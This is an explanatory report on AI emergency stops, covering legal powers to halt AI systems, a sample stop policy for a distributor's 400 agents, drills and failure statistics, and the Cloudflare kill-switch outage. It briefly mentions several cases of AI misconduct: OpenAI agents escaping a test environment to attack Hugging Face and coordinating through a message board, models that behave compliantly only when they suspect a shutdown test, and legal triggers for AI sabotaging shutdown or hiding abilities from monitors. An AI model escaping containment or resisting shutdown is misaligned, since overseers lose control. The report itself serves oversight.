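That four-to-one ratio depends heavily on one of the study's rules, as Perez acknowledges. The rule automatically counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. It appears in both models' stated reasons for 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%.

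The two models agreed only modestly. In 80% of incidents they gave the same answer about what stopped the system, and in 60% they gave the same answer about whether a stop was possible. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, those figures are 0.46 and 0.32, although the scale tends to give low scores when most cases fall into one category. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the answers for five.

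The database behind the 80% figure misses many successful stops, because a company that stops a faulty system before anyone notices has little reason to report it. The line between a stop and a later response is also hard to draw. A security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and went back on patrol, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. The study records no stop in that case, but it counts Uber's suspension of its driverless test cars, after one killed a pedestrian in 2018, as a stop.

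The pattern reversed for systems that act by themselves over many steps, where technology was missing in 30 cases and legal authority in five. That suggests a company like the distributor should build the means to stop before it works on legal authority. But 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study is thin evidence about agents that buy stock. People stopped the more autonomous systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for the least autonomous. Perez can't tell whether the higher rate was because the more autonomous systems were more dangerous or only because they seemed so.

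### The rules as they stand

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those apply to an AI system while it is running. The table lists those three, the European Commission's separate power over general-purpose models, and the main American proposal.

| Rule | Who may order or carry out a stop | What has to happen first |
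|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system, or the company using it | The overseer decides. The company must suspend use if it has reason to think there is a risk |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission, which can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The Commission decides |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
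| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers, or the responsible state agency | A serious incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed kind of incident that has already occurred |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the "stop button" clause, gives no public authority the power to press the button, and the Act doesn't set out what evidence the human overseer needs before pressing it. The Commission can control whether a model is on the market, and a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But this power isn't designed for an emergency that lasts minutes.

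In Korea, a company that receives a request for an emergency shutdown must comply unless it has good cause not to. But any central agency can make the request, and no organization exists to coordinate them. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only to fund research into how it might work. Perez considers Vietnam's national law the most complete because it defines roles for both companies and the state.

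The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed about procedure. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop, and that offer them to others. The Secretary could act after any of four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
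- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practical, and confirm its compliance, which the government would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

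The bill allows a stop order only after an incident, so its threshold is far higher than C/H would suggest, at least for the first harm. Korea's "imminent harm" standard allows earlier action. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, but after escaping the test environment, so lawyers could dispute at length whether the exclusion applies.

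The distributor would not be covered, since it only rents its model. An order would go to the model's provider, and the distributor would learn of it from a notice, perhaps after its agents had stopped responding.

Other American rules are weaker. California and, from January 2027, New York require developers to report an AI incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law specifies what the official who receives the report should do with it. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires companies whose AI controls critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, but it doesn't require them to be able to stop the AI. On September 18, 2026, California's governor issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, which Feldgoise and colleagues mention among several recent proposals. In early October, Perez still found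 no American AI law that lets anyone order a halt to a running system.

In early September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Within a week, the Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a "last-resort power", replying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*).

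### Should governments be able to order a stop?

The main argument for a public power to order stops is that companies don't pay for all the harm they cause. In the first example, a stop costs $1 million and the harm would be $10 million. If four-fifths of that harm fell on other people, the company would lose only $2 million, so it would be in its financial interest to wait until the chance of harm reached 50%. Counting everyone's losses, the threshold should be 10%. Making stops cheaper narrows this gap but doesn't close it. If a stop costs $50,000, the company's threshold is 2.5%, while the threshold counting everyone's losses is 0.5%.

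Governments can also act when no single company can. Containing the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008, required a group of antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Aviation regulators have used such powers for years. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on the 11th, Europe's regulator on the 12th and the US regulator on the 13th, before anyone had established the cause. Planes already in the air could finish their flights. The aircraft returned to service only after Boeing had changed the software and pilots had new training.

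A government without a proper power to order a stop may use whatever law is available. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June was based on export controls, and the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

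One serious objection is that an official who will be blamed for a disaster but not for lost business has the opposite incentive to the engineer's, and will order too many stops. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government replaced it with another order that had the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. One study that Perez cites estimated that about 60,000 jobs were lost, though it is hard to separate the effects of the moratorium from those of the spill itself.

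Officials also know less about a model than its developer does, and they are slow. An agency that needs a day to gather evidence can't help with a fault that does its damage in two minutes. Each additional person who can order a stop is also another person an attacker could impersonate.

The British government rejected a "kill switch" on the grounds that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use it, or build others like it, elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, summarizing a BBC report). This objection holds for a model that foreign criminals are using against British targets, but it is much weaker for agents that run on British servers or control British equipment, because a British order could stop them whatever happened abroad. According to Kelly's article, British firms also rely too much on foreign technology.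 That reliance makes a British order harder to enforce and a foreign government's order more dangerous, but it doesn't justify having no power to order a stop.

The case for a narrow public power is stronger. Perez proposes that an agency should be able to order firms that provide computing power, host models or carry agents' requests to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The order would give reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short time unless renewed, and set the conditions for resuming. Affected firms could get a prompt review. Making orders expire would have addressed part of what went wrong after Deepwater Horizon, and letting the agency act on imminent harm would fix the main weakness of the House bill. Such a power would still be too slow for most faults in a business like the distributor's, which has to rely on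 its own people.

### Who may stop what at the distributor

Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance in the middle of the night, so the distributor should work out its thresholds in advance and express them as conditions that people can observe. The allocation below fits on one page.

| Stop | Who may order it | When | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Any employee, or an automatic rule | The agent does something the employee can't explain | Engineer on duty |
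| All ordering agents | Automatic rule, or the engineer on duty | As soon as an alert fires | Engineer and purchasing manager |
| All pricing agents | Automatic rule, or the engineer on duty | A price falls more than 30% in an hour, or a five-minute check has not explained an alert | Engineer and sales manager |
| All dispatch agents | Engineer on duty or warehouse shift manager | Wrong or unpaid goods are about to leave | Engineer and warehouse manager |
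| All 400 agents | Engineer on duty, alone | The fault affects two activities, or she can't tell how far it has spread | Engineer and operations director |
| All trading | Operations director, or the engineer if the director doesn't answer within five minutes | Nobody knows which records are correct | Operations director and head of finance |
| Power to the servers | Cloud provider, at the engineer's request | The machines ignore every other command | Engineer and operations director |

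Dispatch has stricter conditions than ordering because a needless halt there costs more, and restarting anything larger than a single agent takes two people.

Any employee may recommend a larger stop by calling the engineer. She must answer within two minutes and, if she refuses, write down why. If she doesn't answer, the call goes to a second engineer in another place, who has the same powers and her own key. No one has to ask the sales department first, and no one loses pay or a promotion over a stop ordered in good faith.

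Orders from outside the company also go to the engineer on duty. She confirms each one by calling a number the company already has on file, never one given in the message, because a forged government order would be an easy way to shut the business down. If the order is genuine and legally binding, she carries it out, and the company's lawyers can contest it while the agents are off.

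## Testing a stop and judging it good enough

The distributor's gate may close correctly when engineers install it and fail six months later, although nobody has touched it. An emergency login might expire, a supplier might change the address where it accepts orders, or the colleague with the second key might leave the company. Nobody notices because ordinary work doesn't use any of these.

Such small risks add up quickly. If the stop depends on 20 logins, telephone numbers, network rules and pieces of software, and each has a 1% chance of breaking in any month, the chance that at least one is broken is 18% after a month, 45% after three months and 91% after a year. As with a valve, a proof test restarts the count of months, but only for the items it exercises.

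### From a checklist to a full drill

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Check the inventory | Forgotten agents, expired logins, wrong telephone numbers | Whether anything stops |
| Fire one switch on one agent | A switch that doesn't work on that kind of agent | Trouble between agents, or among staff |
| Stop part of the live service | Unwanted restarts, duplicate orders, hidden links | Overload when all 400 agents return, or slow reactions at night |
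| Unannounced full drill | Delays in noticing and deciding, a weak fallback, a bad restart | Rare failures, or a deliberate attack |

The distributor can check its inventory every night with a program that compares the gate's register with the programs running in the three cloud accounts and the logins recorded by the 12 outside services. Somebody can measure how much the check misses by planting ten harmless unregistered programs beforehand. If the check finds eight, it probably also misses about a fifth of the real unregistered programs, assuming those are no better hidden.

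You can't tell how agents are connected from their permissions alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing software packages to set up their message board. The inventory should therefore list every place that one agent can write to and another can read.

*Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests a hard stop, a spending limit, a pause for human approval and a control that breaks repetitive loops. The distributor should trigger each of its own switches while an agent is halfway through a task, then check the supplier's records to see whether the order still went through.

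Tests of the switches should also include a simple program that ignores every stop command and keeps sending requests. Perez notes that models in shutdown experiments often suspect a test, so a model that complies in a drill might not comply in an emergency. A gate that blocks the program's requests is better evidence that a stop will work than a model's compliance in a drill.

### The Cloudflare outage of December 5, 2025

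A kill switch that has worked well before can still fail on a new kind of target. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out malicious traffic. In December 2025, the company's engineers were increasing how much of each request the filter could examine, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size and wasn't needed at that point, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving rules quickly.

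According to Cloudflare (2025), staff had used this kill switch several times, and they followed the standard procedure. But they had never applied it to a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a fault that had gone undetected for many years caused an error when another piece of code tried to read the rule's missing results.

The change went out at 8:47 a.m. UTC and reached the whole network within about a minute. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 8:50. They reversed the change at 9:11, and service was back to normal at 9:12. For about 25 minutes, visitors got errors on websites that accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. A newer version of the software, written in a language that prevents this kind of mistake, kept working.

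The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the outage as harm from a system meant to improve reliability. It also shows why a company should count successful tests separately for each kind of target. If the distributor has six switches and four kinds of agent, there are 24 combinations to test. Ten successful pauses of a pricing agent are little evidence that pausing a forecasting agent that other agents share will work.

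The kill switch spread its own fault as quickly as it was meant to spread a fix. Cloudflare has since moved most configuration changes to a gradual release with automatic reversal. Gradual release suits a change like the one in December, which turned off an internal tool and wasn't urgent. The distributor still needs a fast stop switch, so it should test each combination on a single agent beforehand, when a hidden fault would do little damage.

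### Breaking things on purpose

Cloud companies often cause failures in their own live systems to test how well the systems cope, a practice called chaos engineering. Netflix made it famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are around to respond. In a typical experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as completed orders per minute, and predict that it will hold steady. They then cause a failure in a small part of the system, compare that part with an untouched one, and end the experiment if the measure crosses a preset limit.

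A stop test succeeds only if the activity ends and doesn't come back. An automatic restart therefore fails the test, even though it would count as a success in a chaos experiment, which checks that the service carries on without the failed part.

On a weekday morning, the distributor could shut down the 80 ordering agents in one cloud account for an hour. It could also cut that account's gate off from the permit issuers, which should make the gate close within five minutes. Suppliers' records would show whether any orders got through, and the restart would show whether the agents repeated half-finished ones. Staff would end the test early if any chilled product was about to run out.

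### The full drill

In an unannounced full drill, only the operations director and an observer know the date. A technician puts a false price on a test product that customers can't see. The engineer on duty receives the usual alert and has to decide what to do, while the observer notes when each step ends. After she stops all 400 agents, staff handle urgent orders by hand for the afternoon, and the agents come back online in stages.

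The observer can end the drill at any time, for example if chilled food has been on the loading bay too long. Everyone also needs to know a phrase that means "this is real", in case a real fault occurs during the drill. The company should pass the smaller tests first, so that it doesn't spend an afternoon discovering an expired password that a nightly check could have found.

Cloudflare built up to a large drill in this way. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that during the company's outages in November and December 2025, security systems kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem. Only a handful of people could use the emergency access, and it covered few tools. The company created backup access to 18 key services, ran exercises with small teams, and held a drill with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026. Cloudflare's account of the drill gives no times and lists no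 faults, so it doesn't show how well the emergency access worked.

### What a run of successful drills proves

Suppose a stop fails with probability p each time, independently. The chance that n drills in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table uses the exact formula and assumes two full drills a year.

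| Drills without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6 months |
| 4 | 53% | 2 years |
| 12 | 22% | 6 years |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 150 years |

Sixty perfect drills therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 5%. The distributor would need about 300 perfect drills to show by drills alone that a stop meets level 2 of the process-plant standard, which requires a failure probability below 1%. Real stops also count if somebody records them properly, but Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June, which exercised both a full stop and a staged restart, adds only one.

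These limits are optimistic if the drills are too alike. Sixty drills on weekday mornings with the same engineer are weak evidence that the stop will work on a Sunday night with a new one. Big updates are also a problem, because the earlier drills tested a different system. If one drill fails, the company needs 93 drills in total, instead of about 60, to support the same 5% limit. In practice it should start counting again from zero, since it will have changed the stop to fix the fault.

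### Filling the gap with smaller tests

The company can test the parts of a stop much more often than the whole. Suppose a year of tests produces no failures.

| Part of the stop | How often the company tests it | Tests in a year | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks a test agent | Hourly | 8,760 | 0.03% |
| Engineer answers an alert | Twice a week | 104 | 2.8% |
| Emergency login opens the gate's controls | Weekly | 52 | 5.6% |
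| Saved prices load correctly | Weekly, on a test product | 52 | 5.6% |

If the parts fail independently, and the stop fails only when one of them does, the upper limit on the whole stop's chance of failing is also 5.6%. One test of every part then counts as one test of the whole chain, so the company has the equivalent of 52 full tests, and the extra tests of some parts can only strengthen the evidence. Two full drills would have left the limit at 78%. The least-tested part sets the limit. Testing the gate every minute would therefore not lower it, but testing the login and the prices twice a week would halve it.

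This calculation misses faults that appear only when parts work together. At Cloudflare, the kill switch skipped the rule as intended and the code that followed had worked for years, but the two failed in combination. The company still needs full drills to look for such faults, even though it can never run enough of them to prove a low failure rate.

The table also leaves out judgment. An engineer can answer every alert promptly and still misread one. The company can test this by giving engineers recordings of old alerts, some real and some false, and asking them what they would stop. People who know it is an exercise will probably do better than they would during a real alert at 3 a.m., so the results are a best case.

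Some stops can't be rehearsed. The distributor can't ask its cloud provider to cut the power to a building full of other companies' servers for practice. It has to use analysis instead, as Colgan and colleagues did. The distributor can list everything each step depends on and ask what would happen if it were missing. This finds only the failures somebody thinks of. If full drills keep turning up problems that the analysis missed, the distributor should trust the analysis less for the stops it can't test.

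### What developers disclose about their stops

A company buying AI agents will find little published evidence about how well the agents stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documents for 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had no documented stop even though they could act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so a customer with one faulty agent would have to stop the healthy ones too.

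Two-thirds of the agents in this index had a documented stop, although Perez cites it as evidence that most developers disclose almost nothing about oversight or stop features. Documentation doesn't show that a stop has been tested, and Staufer and colleagues tested none themselves. They found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on outside testing for 23.

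Claude Code shows that a documented stop may not always work. It was the only agent for which the index found information in all eight safety categories, and its entry states that the user can pause or stop it at any time. But its command for stopping background tasks failed in every test by Li, Huang and colleagues. The index may also undercount stops, because some developers may not have mentioned theirs. Only four of the 30 companies provided substantive comments when asked to correct their entries.

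Newer evidence from companies that use agents is weaker. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (October 2026) reported a Salt Security survey in which 17.5% of respondents could automatically interrupt their agents and 12.5% fully tracked what the agents did. Salt sells security software, so it benefits from alarming results. Also, a company without an automatic stop may still have a manual one.

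A buyer should ask the developer when it last tested a stop, what times it recorded and what faults it found. The buyer should then repeat the test on its own systems.

### The distributor's acceptance record

An acceptance record lists the results of a full drill beside limits the company set beforehand. This example, with invented figures, covers a pricing fault on a busy afternoon, when the company has 20 minutes before its losses become unacceptable. The drill assumes that the gate's rule against large price cuts has failed and that the fault has also affected ordering, so the engineer has to stop all 400 agents.

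| Entry | Fails if | First drill | Repeat drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of full drill | More than six months ago | October 14 | November 18 |
| Detection | Over 4 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| Verification | Over 4 minutes | 4 | 3 |
| Decision | Over 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| Transmission | Over 2 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Execution | Over 2 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| Tail, until the right prices are back | Over 5 minutes | **15** | 4 |
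| Total stop latency | Over 18 minutes | **26** | 14 |
| Actions, people, permissions, judgments, ordering rules | Any count above 10, 2, 3, 1, 3 | 5, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| Stop cost over five hours | Over $6,000 | **$8,000** | $5,000 |
| Urgent orders handled by hand | Under 20 an hour | **15** | 20 |
| Duplicate orders after restart | Any | **6** | None |
| Other faults found | Any that could block the stop | **Second engineer's key had expired** | One old telephone number, since corrected |

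The stop failed the first drill even though the gate closed within a minute. The plan allowed 15 minutes for restoring the prices, which is too long on a busy afternoon. Before the repeat drill, the engineers prepared a command that loads the last approved prices all at once. They also gave every order a unique key, which eliminated the duplicate orders that had cost $3,000 in staff time to sort out.

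The complexity counts come from what people actually did. The plan called for three actions by one person, but in the first drill the engineer needed two extra actions and a colleague's help. If the company had copied the counts from the plan, it would have missed this extra work.

The record should also name who confirmed that the agents had stopped and who approved their restart, and someone who didn't build the gate should sign it. Perez finds that none of the EU AI Act's notification duties requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running, and that no instrument he surveyed specifies who may authorize a restart. At the distributor, the observer can confirm the stop, and the engineer and operations director can approve the restart.

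If a failed test has no consequences, the company will get used to recording failures. Between the two drills, staff had to approve every price change the pricing agents suggested in the afternoon. A new version of the rented model, a new outside service or a change to the gate also suspends the acceptance until the company has repeated the affected tests.

A passing result can also become invalid when business picks up. If orders double before Christmas, the company has only ten minutes to stop the system, so the 14-minute stop that passed in November is too slow. Staff then have to go back to approving prices until the rush is over or the stop is faster.
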